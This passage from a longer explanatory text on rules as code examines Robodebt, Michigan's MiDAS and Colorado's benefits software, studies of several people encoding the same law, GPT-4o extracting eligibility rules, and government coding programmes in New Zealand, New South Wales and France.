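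## Robodebt and other benefit systems that enforced rules automatically

Unlike users of The DAO and Mango Markets, people who claim unemployment benefits cannot choose whether to trust the software that handles their money. A government can use an executable rule to take money from claimants without going to court first. Australia did this from July 2015 to November 2019 with an automated debt-collection system that became known as Robodebt. In July 2023, a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported that the system's calculations were inaccurate and unlawful.

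### A year's income over 26 fortnights

Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, required recipients to report their income every fortnight. The law also set benefits by the fortnight, so a person with irregular work might qualify for the full amount in one fortnight and nothing in the next. Employers gave the tax office only one total for the year, or for the part of the year they said the person had worked. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

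A hypothetical worker earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and spends the second half on benefits with no income. In a simplified version of the real test, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight, first half | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income per fortnight, second half | A$0 | A$1,000 |
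| Benefit due per fortnight, second half | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Debt to Centrelink | A$0 | A$5,850 |

This person reported everything correctly and received the right amount, but now appears to owe A$5,850. A 10% penalty would add another A$585.

Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same wage every fortnight, but it gives wrong results when income varies, even for people who stay on benefits all year. Under the same simplified test, someone who earns A$2,000 every second fortnight and nothing in between would appear to have been overpaid A$400 every four weeks. Many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs with this kind of income. Murphy (2021), the Federal Court judge who approved the first settlement with the victims, wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that the problem with averaging should have been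 obvious to the senior officials and ministers in charge.

### Proving that a debt did not exist

A discrepancy between the two sets of figures does not prove that anyone received too much. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer would look at the file, speak to the recipient and, if necessary, use legal powers to get information from the employer. The new system left that work to the recipient:

1. The software sent a letter saying that the tax office's figures differed from the person's own, and asking the person to confirm or correct them by a deadline.
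2. If the person did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the software assumed that the averaged income was correct.
3. It recalculated the benefit, and a second letter told the person how much to repay.
4. Centrelink collected the money by reducing current benefits, taking tax refunds or sending private debt collectors.

AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating Robodebt debts and notifying recipients during the main automated phase. Officers had averaged income before then, but only in limited circumstances, and often the recipient agreed that the result was accurate.

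Recipients often had to find payslips or bank statements from up to five years earlier, though nobody had told them they would need these records. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the letters did not explain how a debt had arisen and for certain periods gave no phone number. The royal commission also heard evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts without payslips or bank statements. A Centrelink employee alleged to a journalist in January 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already provided.

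Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) recounts the case of Deanna Amato, a local government worker who had received a student benefit in 2012. Centrelink sent eight letters to an old address, which she had no duty to update because she no longer received benefits, and she never saw them. She learned of her alleged debt of A$2,754 when Centrelink took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she sued, Centrelink used its powers to ask her former employer and her bank what she had earned, then recalculated the debt as A$1.48.

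Amato's lawyers argued that Centrelink had reversed the burden of proof. By law, a person owes Centrelink money only if they received more than they were entitled to, which depends on what they earned in each fortnight. Failing to answer a letter is not evidence of that income. The 10% penalty could lawfully be added only if the person had knowingly given misleading information or had failed to provide information the law required, and an average of their income could not show either.

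Murphy's 2021 declaration is limited to debts for which Centrelink relied solely on averaged tax data, with no other evidence that the person had earned a steady income. Averaging could have been lawful where such evidence existed, such as payslips showing the same wage every fortnight.

### Who knew, and when

The first legal warning came in late 2014, before the system existed, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A separate department, Human Services, ran Centrelink and wanted the new system. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a later judgment in the same case, quotes the Royal Commission on what followed. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that the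 plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the draft proposal for cabinet said that no new legislation would be needed. The draft did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

Human Services then received a warning from a pilot. The commission concluded from the results that 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably wrong because of averaging (report reproduced in part in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). Legal experts publicly explained the problem about three years before the system ended, as law professor Terry Carney (2019) pointed out when the government gave in.

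The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, rejected averaging in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017. Each decision helped the person who appealed, but Centrelink kept using the same method on everyone else. The government never appealed any of these decisions to a court, which could have settled the question for everybody. Murphy thought that accepting the decisions or appealing them would have prevented much of the hardship.

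The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry in early 2017. The Royal Commission found that the Department of Social Services concealed critical information from the Ombudsman and presented the system as lawful. When the Ombudsman raised the issue again in 2018, officials replied that averaging used the best available evidence and affected only people who had not taken the chance to provide their own evidence.

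The commission said the system persisted because of pressure for savings and a culture in which managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved, so a false debt that nobody challenged counted as a success. The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, heard about the Centrelink employee's allegations on 10 January 2017 and dictated a reply to the journalist in less than 15 minutes. The reply did not address the claim that the debts were wrong.

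### Refunds and later findings

The government gave in only when a court was about to rule on averaging. A week after Amato's lawyers filed their arguments in November 2019, Centrelink stopped raising debts based on averages alone. Later that month, the government conceded that her debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were all unlawful.

According to the two Federal Court judgments, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission gives slightly lower totals, A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts and A$746 million in refunds. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the cost to government agencies alone at A$971 million.

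Robodebt also caused harm that refunds could not undo. The commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the government claimed debts from them, and found that these deaths had not led either department to review the whole system. Other victims told the court about serious anxiety, financial hardship and the shame of being treated as welfare cheats.

In 2021 Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of the refunds, mainly to compensate people for the time they had been without their money. More than half of those paid received less than A$300, according to Money magazine. Murphy remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually more likely than a conspiracy, and he saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the system was unlawful.

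After the Royal Commission made further documents public, the victims claimed that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to the law. The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025, and Beach approved it in June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation, and about 125,000 people had registered for it, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which may pay more. Beach thought the case against the officials was even stronger for the period from 2017 onward, when the problems were well known, but because of the settlement, no court will decide whether they broke the law.

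Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, NACC (2026), reported in March that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the 2015 cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*.

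### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had already made a similar mistake with MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), which looked for people who had been overpaid and also decided whether they had committed fraud. Government Technology reports that it did so without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, on cases dating back to 2007.

The Michigan Supreme Court described the procedure in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. When MiDAS found unreported income or another discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. It made a finding of fraud if the claimant did not answer within ten days or gave answers that it interpreted as admitting a deliberate falsehood. The software therefore inferred intent, which fraud requires, from a ticked box or a missing reply. The penalty could be four times the disputed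 benefits. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, poor notice in 2014 kept accused people from appealing in time.

MiDAS used averages too. If someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job, averaging would assign them wages of $500 a week for the whole quarter, including the weeks on benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed using such averages to show that someone had worked while claiming benefits.

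The best-known estimate of the error rate, 93%, comes from an early review in which the state found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The State of Michigan later reviewed all 62,784 fraud penalties from the period that people had not appealed. Of these, 40,195 had been decided entirely by computer, and the state reversed 85% of them. The other 22,589 cases had started automatically and then gone to an investigator. The state reversed about 44,000 findings in all, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), which implies that it reversed about 44% of the cases that had gone to an investigator.

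Human review therefore seems to have roughly halved the error rate, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Part of the reason it did not help more is that a person who checks a result by the same faulty method will often confirm it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, midway through the review of cases in which staff had taken part, 72% of the reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter.

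The agency refunded $20.8 million and required trained staff to decide every fraud case. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman* that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process (fair notice and a chance to respond). The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year. It kept using MiDAS for other work and was still preparing to replace it in April 2024, according to WEMU (2024).

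### Colorado's accidental rules

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American law professor Danielle Citron, describes a less deliberate failure than those in Australia and Michigan, where officials chose the faulty method. In 2004, Colorado introduced a computer system to decide who qualified for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) and other benefits. Its programmers had to translate thousands of pages of regulations into code, and Citron reports that more than 900 of the resulting rules were wrong.

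One of these rules denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. Another made caseworkers ask food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, though no law required an answer. Nobody in authority had decided on these changes. The programmers' interpretation of the law had departed from the law itself, and the software applied their version to everyone.

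Citron considered this a problem of democratic procedure as well as accuracy. An American agency that wants to change a regulation usually has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments. Programmers who misread the regulation can change its effect without doing either. Few people can see the code, so applicants and judges may never learn that the rule has changed. An appeal does not help if the person hearing it assumes the computer applied the law correctly.

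She proposed that agencies publish their source code, test it against sample cases and record the rules behind each decision. She also proposed that officials who rely on a computer's decision at a hearing be required to explain in detail why they trust it, and she advised against automating decisions that call for discretion.

### Would published code have stopped Robodebt?

Supporters of rules as code argue that open, tested code would have exposed Robodebt's error. Anyone could have entered the example above, with A$26,000 earned in six months and nothing in the next six, and seen that the software calculated a debt that did not exist in law. In line with this argument, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. Critics answer that a bad rule harmed so many people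 because it was automated.

Colorado's errors are the best evidence for the supporters. The regulations were public and the code departed from them, so a lawyer with a set of test cases could have found many of the mistakes. Careful coders can interpret the same law differently, but that does not explain why the code required cancer patients to meet an income limit that no law contains.

Robodebt fits this argument less well because its error was in the income figure, as when an oracle gives a smart contract the wrong price. An official coded version of the income test would have correctly calculated that a person with an income of A$1,000 was due A$50. To catch the error, the government would have had to publish and test its method of establishing the facts as well as its coded version of the law, and many rules-as-code projects cover only the law.

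Ignorance was not the main obstacle either. The Department of Social Services had its lawyers' advice in 2014, before anyone built the system. A duty to publish the complete method could still have made a difference in 2015, by making it much harder to claim to cabinet that nothing would change. But by early 2017 critics understood averaging well enough to attack it in public, and the government kept using it for almost three more years. Publication might have brought the criticism forward by a year or so, without giving anyone outside the government the power to stop the system.

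Good evidence supports the critics' claim about scale. Human Services had previously reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each year of tax data. Robodebt's first stage covered 866,857 across three years of data, about 14 times as many per year. Reviewing that many by the old method would have required far more staff, and the expected savings depended on not needing them. RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* quotes the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina as saying that human judgement failed, not the machine. That is a fair account of who was to blame, but the same misjudgement would have affected far fewer people if officers had been reviewing files one at a time.

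Australia has since changed some of its procedures. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such failures. One of those causes is that the people who could stop the system were not the people harmed by its mistakes. Australian ministers could have switched Robodebt off on any day for four years, but the letters went to other people. The owners of the frozen Parity wallets, by contrast, badly wanted a repair but had no power to make one.

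Changing the second step of the process would have prevented many of the false debts without new technology. If an official had contacted the employer or the bank when a person didn't reply, as eventually happened for Amato, Centrelink would have known from the start that she owed A$1.48.

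## What happens when several people encode the same law

Programmers at Colorado's benefits agency misread the rules on cancer patients when they encoded the regulations. Nobody outside the agency had encoded the same regulations, so there was no second version to compare with theirs that might have revealed the mistake. Researchers have since given several people the same law to encode and compared what they wrote.

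### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit looks ideal to automate because it is a number and drivers can break it without meaning to. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay and colleagues had 52 programmers each write a program that issued mock speeding tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy West Point and had two weeks. They all used the same list of speed limits and the same data from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute. One group had to implement the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

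The number of tickets for that single commute ranged from zero to as many as there were sensor readings above the limit, according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*. To see how this can happen, suppose a sensor takes one reading a second where the limit is 40 mph, and a car drives at 42 mph for 100 seconds, at 40 mph for 10 seconds and at 47 mph for 50 seconds.

| The program issues one ticket for | Tickets |
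|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 150 |
| Each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| Each stretch more than 5 mph above it | 1 |
| Each stretch more than 10 mph above it | 0 |

The limit makes 42 mph illegal but doesn't determine how many offences a driver commits in 100 seconds at that speed. Police officers with speed guns rarely face that question, since they take a reading and write one ticket. They also usually ignore the first 5 to 10 mph over the limit. On hills, the Prius exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set to the legal speed, so a program without tolerance would have fined a driver who was trying to comply.

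According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all but one said no, and the one who agreed wanted a back door with a personal exemption.

Part of the spread came from the different instructions, so the experiment overstates how much programmers with identical instructions would disagree. The students were also untrained in law. But a police department could plausibly give a contractor any of these instructions, or none. Shay's team concluded that people with authority to make rules should write the specification and test the result.

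Four members of the team later argued for keeping some human judgement in automated enforcement. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) point out that a program needs every decision about context to be made in advance. They propose that when a government automates one stage of enforcement, such as detection, it should deliberately keep people involved at another. They accept that automation can make enforcement more consistent and reduce biased use of discretion. But that consistency holds only where the same program is used, so if two towns hired different contractors, one could count 150 offences in a drive where the other counted none.

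### Three lawyers and the Copyright Act

In late 2020, researchers at Queensland University of Technology ran a similar comparison with people who did have legal training. Three research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act over two weeks, coding for up to seven and a half hours each week. In the first week they worked alone on four exceptions that let people use others' work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. At the start of the second week they spent two hours agreeing on a list of key terms. Then they separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it.

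They used Turnip, a language in which the coder first defines terms, most of them either true or false, and then combines them into if-then rules. To measure similarity, the researchers divided the number of terms two coders had in common by the average number the two had written, and did the same for rules. If one coder wrote 40 terms, another wrote 60 and five matched, the similarity was 5 divided by 50, or 10%. The researchers measured again after standardising names and tenses in the code, removing words such as "the" and repairing rules that would not run.

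| Average similarity | Week 1, working alone | Week 2, with agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The measure compares the wording of the code, not the answers it gives, so the 0% is less alarming than it looks. A coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two, and tidying alone raised the match between the first week's terms from 4% to 40%. The rise in the second week is also partly automatic, since everyone had the same list to draw on. The study had three coders and used different sections each week, so its figures cannot predict how another team would do, as the researchers acknowledge. But more than 60% of the rules did not match even with an agreed vocabulary and tidied code.

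One provision gives copyright owners control over the commercial rental of sound recordings of their work. It covers literary works "other than a computer program". In simplified form, two of the coders wrote:

```
Coder 1:
    literary work AND NOT computer program => exclusive rental right

Coder 2:
    literary work    => exclusive rental right
    computer program => no exclusive rental right
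    the second rule overrides the first
```

The researchers considered both versions technically sound and found the first simpler. The versions agree whenever the user states whether the work is a computer program, but can disagree if the user leaves the question blank. In the logic behind Turnip, a rule applies only when all its conditions have been established, so Coder 1's version does not grant the right. Coder 2's version grants it unless somebody establishes that the work is a program. The choice of layout therefore determines who loses when information is missing. Robodebt raised the same issue when it treated an unanswered letter as proof of income.

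Other differences required legal judgement. One coder treated "research or study" as a single condition and another split it in two. The researchers thought the split version fitted the law better, because an Australian court had considered the two words separately. The same section lists five matters that "shall" count in deciding whether a use is fair. One coder recorded them as ordinary facts instead of obligations, so the code did not require anyone to consider them. A syntax check would not have caught this, because the code was valid.

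To resolve such differences, the researchers read the words in the context of the whole Act and in light of its purpose, as Australian courts do. They also ran some preliminary tests against decided cases. Some questions remained open, such as whether a news report had given "sufficient acknowledgment" of somebody's work. The coders marked the terms involved with an asterisk and a note that a person had to decide. They could not ask a court to settle these questions in advance, because Australian federal courts rule only on actual disputes.

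### A statute and its regulator's guide

A team that encoded the British Nationality Act in 1986 reported "little difficulty" in resolving its ambiguities, as Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) recount in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*. Burdon and colleagues' own project, which began in 2021 with the company Realta Logic, was harder. Three legally trained coders encoded an Australian law that makes firms specify which customers each financial product is meant for, along with the financial regulator's guide to that law.

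Financial firms wanted code they could use in automated compliance systems, but the law combines precise rules with broad principles and discretion. The guide adds examples of how the regulator interprets the law. Suppose the law requires a product to suit its customers, and the guide gives a retired person with modest savings as an example of someone it would not suit. If a coder turns that example into a condition, the program is precise but treats guidance as a binding rule. Without the condition, the code keeps to the statute, but somebody has to judge each case.

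Burdon and colleagues classify such choices using three "mindsets" from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. A technocratic coder looks for a technological way to achieve the regulator's aims, a coherentist coder tries to keep the law consistent and stable, and a regulatory-instrumental coder asks whether a rule achieves its policy purpose. They conclude that complex laws need a combination of these approaches, and object to coders who default to a literal reading without considering alternatives. The scheme should help a team explain why it chose one reading, but two teams could follow it carefully and still choose differently.

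### Adding a lawyer to the team

A common recommendation is to pair programmers with lawyers. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Code-ifying the Law* with 15 teams at a US university. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to turn a short excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a web tool that showed people which of their debts would survive bankruptcy.

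The excerpt covers three kinds of debt. Domestic support obligations, such as child support, and debts from fraud survive. Certain education debts also survive unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt has to be assessed separately, but only two of the 15 tools did this correctly, one from each type of team.

Some tools stopped asking questions as soon as a user reported owing child support, so a person who also had a student loan would never learn that bankruptcy might cancel it. Others treated the separate items as connected, so that a debt from fraud disappeared if the person also had education debt. One programmer said this "doesn't seem right" but was what the text seemed to mean.

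The law students generally understood the law correctly, but errors arose when they explained it to their programming partners. Five of the six wrote an outline, diagram or similar plan for their partners, but several plans did not cover a person with more than one kind of debt. The programmers then guessed, or followed the written plan even after their partners had corrected it aloud. In half of these teams, the law student took no part in testing. The pair that succeeded kept returning to the statute and explaining their work to each other.

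Only one of six teams succeeded in one group and one of nine in the other, which is too few to show whether lawyers help. The participants were mostly students working to a short deadline, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to well-funded commercial projects. The study is more persuasive about clear laws. Mohun and Roberts recommended coding prescriptive rules because such rules leave little room for interpretation, but 13 teams got the settled part of the law wrong and did not notice. Testing the programs with an imaginary debtor who had both child support and a student loan would have exposed many of the mistakes in minutes.

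### Four sources of disagreement

Even careful coders can disagree, because legal texts leave some choices open. Common causes are ambiguous syntax, cross-references, undefined terms and facts that the code cannot determine without outside input.

| Cause | Example | What the coder has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous syntax | An invented grant for people who are "unemployed or disabled and over 60" | Whether the age limit applies to unemployed people |
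| Cross-reference | A right over adaptations of "the first-mentioned work" in the Copyright Act | Which work the phrase refers to |
| Undefined term | "Undue hardship" in the Bankruptcy Code | Which test of hardship to use |
| Facts outside the code | Copying an article for "research or study" | Whose account of the copier's purpose to accept |

Code needs brackets that English leaves out. For the invented grant, "(unemployed or disabled) and over 60" excludes an unemployed person of 30, whereas "unemployed or (disabled and over 60)" includes them. Such choices multiply quickly. Burdon and colleagues cite an analysis that found 48 possible readings of a two-sentence provision.

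The cross-reference has a correct reading, but the coder has to work backwards through the section to find it. If someone turns a novel into a play, the "first-mentioned work" is the novel, and the provision gives the novel's copyright owner rights over performances of the play. A coder who takes the phrase to mean the play would give those rights to the wrong person.

"Undue hardship" has more than one accepted meaning. According to Escher and colleagues, most US appeals courts require debtors to prove that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to pay. Courts in two regions use a more lenient test that weighs all the circumstances. A national tool therefore has to account for where the debtor lives, and a judge must still decide whether the hardship is severe enough. The tools in the study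 tended to encode the law as stricter than it is.

A drafter can fix the brackets and the cross-reference before anyone uses the code. Legislators could also define hardship by income, but they would then be settling unusual cases "in the dark", as Hart put it. However the law is drafted, a program that needs to establish why somebody copied an article has to rely on that person's own answer or on other evidence, and either can be false.

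The speeding tickets, by contrast, differed mainly because the students disagreed about how much of the law to enforce. Police officers had been deciding this by habit, and the text of a speed limit does not cover it.

### Language models as coders

Language models can now do much of this translation. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a March 2025 report, describes four experiments by Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute. The researchers used seven states' eligibility rules for Medicaid and for SNAP, the US food assistance program. They asked chatbots questions about eligibility, had GPT-4o summarise official policy manuals, and tested how well it could extract machine-readable rules and write code.

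With the manuals, GPT-4o was usually accurate but left a lot out. Two reviewers, who were not experts in the states' policies, scored its answers from 1 to 5:

| Program | State averages for accuracy | State averages for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP | 4.16 to 4.84 | 1.74 to 3.16 |
| Medicaid | 4.32 to 5.00 | 2.26 to 2.95 |

Omissions matter more in code than in a summary, because code that lacks a condition will approve or reject the wrong people. One answer, about who could get SNAP in Georgia, was wrong as well as incomplete. The model listed being 53 to 59 years old and volunteering for a work program among the criteria, apparently presenting the conditions for one group of recipients as conditions for everyone. Software built on that answer would have rejected most eligible people.

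The Georgetown researchers concluded that models coded policies better when the prompts were detailed and the policies were simple, and that complex logic still required outside knowledge and human oversight. These models date from 2024 and current ones are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to what a model could do now. But some of the obstacles were in the documents. California's Medicaid manual included scanned pages on which officials had crossed out revoked policies in pen, and the Texas Medicaid guide left its income rules on a separate web page. Even an excellent model will produce the wrong code if it receives an outdated rule or only part of the policy.

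The researchers want humans to review the output, but review helps only if the reviewers can recognise a mistake. Escher's participants missed errors in tools they had built themselves, and some of Michigan's fraud investigators had relied on the same averaged wages as the software.

An agency that uses a model also needs to know whether the model would produce the same rules twice. The Georgetown scores for the manuals cannot show this, because they cover 228 responses, one to each of 19 prompts for each of 12 state programs. The researchers warn that running a prompt again may give a different response, since companies keep updating their models.

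It would be useful to have the model encode the policy several times and run every version on the same 100 imaginary households. Comparing the text of the programs instead would be misleading, as with the Queensland coders, because different code can give identical answers. If two versions disagree on four households, at least one version is wrong in each case, and a person can look up the rule. If they agree on all 100, they may still share a mistake, so somebody who knows the law has to work out at least some of the answers independently.

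## Government rules-as-code programmes in New Zealand, New South Wales and France

Government teams in New Zealand, New South Wales and France have had more time than most of the coders in these experiments, who had a few hours or weeks and no official standing. The teams could also ask the officials who write and apply the rules. New Zealand and New South Wales have mostly used code to tell people how the law applies to them, while France has used it since about 1990 to calculate its national income tax.

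### New Zealand's Better Rules

For three weeks from late January 2018, New Zealand's Service Innovation Lab, a government team, brought together people from several agencies and professions to find out how to write legislation that both humans and computers could use. The New Zealand Government's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (2018) describes their experiments. They modelled the concepts, decisions and sequence of steps in legislation, and produced examples as legal text, pseudocode and software. The approach became known as Better Rules. According to OECD OPSI's *Better Rules Better Outcomes*, its supporters hoped that officials would catch errors while drafting and could announce a rule change simultaneously to every system that relied on the rule.

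The exercise also showed how often laws rely on paper processes. A member of the team complained to Apolitical, in *New Zealand explores machine readable laws to transform government*, about how many laws require a signature, a witness or something sent by post. Drafters can remove such a requirement if they notice it in time.

New Zealand's work produced modest tools, including the rates rebate calculator and a questionnaire that tells people what financial help they qualify for. The Service Innovation Lab's *Legislation as Code* describes a pilot in which Wellington City Council began to code part of its district plan to guide people through planning consent applications. Five years after the experiment, much of the work was still exploratory. Digital Government Hub's *Digital Legal Systems Lab* (2023) reports that the national land agency and local councils were looking at how to turn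 planning rules into reusable code, and proposes a shared space where government and business could test such systems.

### Whether code should have the force of law

Some supporters wanted to go further than calculators and publish a coded version alongside every new law. Morris (2019), in *The Fight Over Rules As Code*, calls this a major idea in the movement and describes Pia Andrews's work on it in the New South Wales government. If the two versions conflicted, somebody would have to decide which one was the law.

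In March 2021, Tom Barraclough, Curtis Barnes and Hamish Fraser published *Legislation as Code for New Zealand*, a study paid for by the New Zealand Law Foundation, a charity that funds legal research. They concluded that Parliament should not enact legislation in code. According to the foundation, they reasoned that this would undermine the separation of powers and the role of the judiciary, and give the executive too much power.

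Suppose a benefit is only for single people, and the agency's program treats anyone who shares an address with another adult as having a partner. A woman who rents a room in a man's house loses the benefit and goes to court. If the program is only the agency's way of applying the statute, the judge can read the word "single", look at how she lives and find that the program is wrong. If Parliament has enacted the program itself, its answer is the law, and the judge has no separate text to check it against. The officials and contractors who wrote the code would then have decided a question that normally belongs to the courts, and few members of Parliament could have noticed when they voted on it.

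Canada's federal statutes have two official versions, English and French, with equal force. When the two differ, judges look for a meaning that both can bear, which works because each text leaves some room for interpretation. The same approach would not work for a law with official versions in text and code, because a program gives one answer in each case. A judge who disagrees with that answer has to overrule the program, so the program does not have the same force as the text.

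The New Zealand researchers opposed making code law, but did not object to coded models of the law. Scoop summarised their view in the headline *'Legislation Should Not Be Code, But Law As Code Is The Future'*. Their conclusion seems right, and accepting it loses little of practical value, because a government can publish code, correct it and promise not to penalise anyone who relied on it, without giving the code legal force.

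### A gaming regulation in New South Wales

In 2020, New South Wales published a machine-readable version of its Community Gaming Regulation alongside the written one, according to Digital NSW's *An Australian first NSW translating rules as code to make compliance easy*. The regulation sets conditions for games such as raffles run by charities, clubs and businesses. The coded version ran on OpenFisca, an open-source platform for coding rules, and companies could build it into their own systems. iTnews' *NSW govt makes its first regulation machine-readable* reports that the first tool to use it was a questionnaire for organisers on the website of the consumer agency, NSW Fair Trading.

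The regulation was well suited to coding because many of the facts needed to apply it were amounts of money. When the Australasian Legal Information Institute (AustLII), a free legal database, also coded it, the program required the gross proceeds, the value of the prizes and the amount returned to players, among other amounts (Mowbray 2020, *Community Gaming Regulation 2020 (NSW)*). The government team also limited the scope of its work. OpenFisca NSW's presentation *Rules as Code* lists things the team was not doing, including "RoboJudges", "RoboDebt" and "Automatic Anything".

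AustLII wrote its own program for the regulation within 24 hours of hearing about the government's. Because the two programs are independent, anyone can check them against each other by describing the same imaginary raffle to both and comparing the answers, which Colorado's benefits agency never had a way to do.

The NSW Government's *Community Gaming Regulation 2020* (2020) has been a poor test of whether official code can keep up with the law, because coders had no amendments to follow for more than four years. The text dated 26 June 2020 was still current in November 2024. AustLII last updated its coded version in October 2020, and it is unclear whether anyone still maintains the government's version.

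### How France computes income tax

France's tax code runs to about 3,500 pages and changes every year. Taxpayers log in to a government website, find a form that is usually already filled in, correct it if necessary and submit it. The tax authority, the Direction générale des finances publiques (DGFiP), then calculates the tax with its own software.

*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) describes the software that France's tax authority, the DGFiP, uses to calculate income tax. The DGFiP writes the tax rules in M, a language it designed for the purpose in 1990. The 2018 version of the rules had about 92,000 lines. In 1995 the DGFiP needed to handle tax that depends on returns from several years, which M could not express. It no longer had anyone who could extend M, so it added a second program, written in the general-purpose language C, to run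 the rules several times with different inputs. After requests under France's freedom of information law, the DGFiP published most of the M rules but kept the second program secret for security reasons, so outsiders could not reproduce a tax bill.

Merigoux and his colleagues set out to rebuild the whole calculation. They had the published rules, but no exact account of how a computer should run them, and M has odd habits. A box that a taxpayer leaves blank is "undefined", which is different from zero. Suppose a rule gives a larger tax break to households with more than two children. In simplified form:

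```
if children + 0 > 2:
    tax break = the larger amount
else:
    tax break = the minimum amount
```

The "+ 0" turns a blank into a zero. Without it, a household that left the box blank would get neither amount, because in M, testing whether an undefined value is greater than two gives an undefined answer, which makes the whole result undefined.

The researchers needed more than a year to work out such behaviour. They made up tax returns, typed them into the DGFiP's online simulator by hand and adjusted their theory of how M worked until it gave the same results. This persuaded the DGFiP to take them seriously and let them into its offices to read the secret code, on condition that they took nothing away.

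Mlang, the replacement software, passed every test in the DGFiP's private collection, which Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, puts at 476 usable cases for 2018. According to the project's documentation, MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler*, the tests establish that the new software calculates what the old software did, but not that either follows the tax code. If the DGFiP misread an article in 1995, Mlang repeats the error. Bae adds that in evaluations of coded law generally, the people who write the correct answers have usually read the same law as the coders, so a program can score well by making the same mistake they did.

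### A default and its exception

While they were rebuilding the old system, some of the same researchers designed a language for writing a better one. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) observe that programmers tend to list the special cases first and end with "otherwise", while statutes usually give the general rule first and modify it later, sometimes many pages later. If a programmer rearranges the law to suit an ordinary programming language, a lawyer can hardly compare the code with the text.

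Their main example is an American rule about people who sell their home. Someone who has owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the past five years pays no tax on the first $250,000 of profit. A later paragraph replaces that figure with $500,000 for certain married couples. In simplified form, Catala keeps the order of the statute:

```
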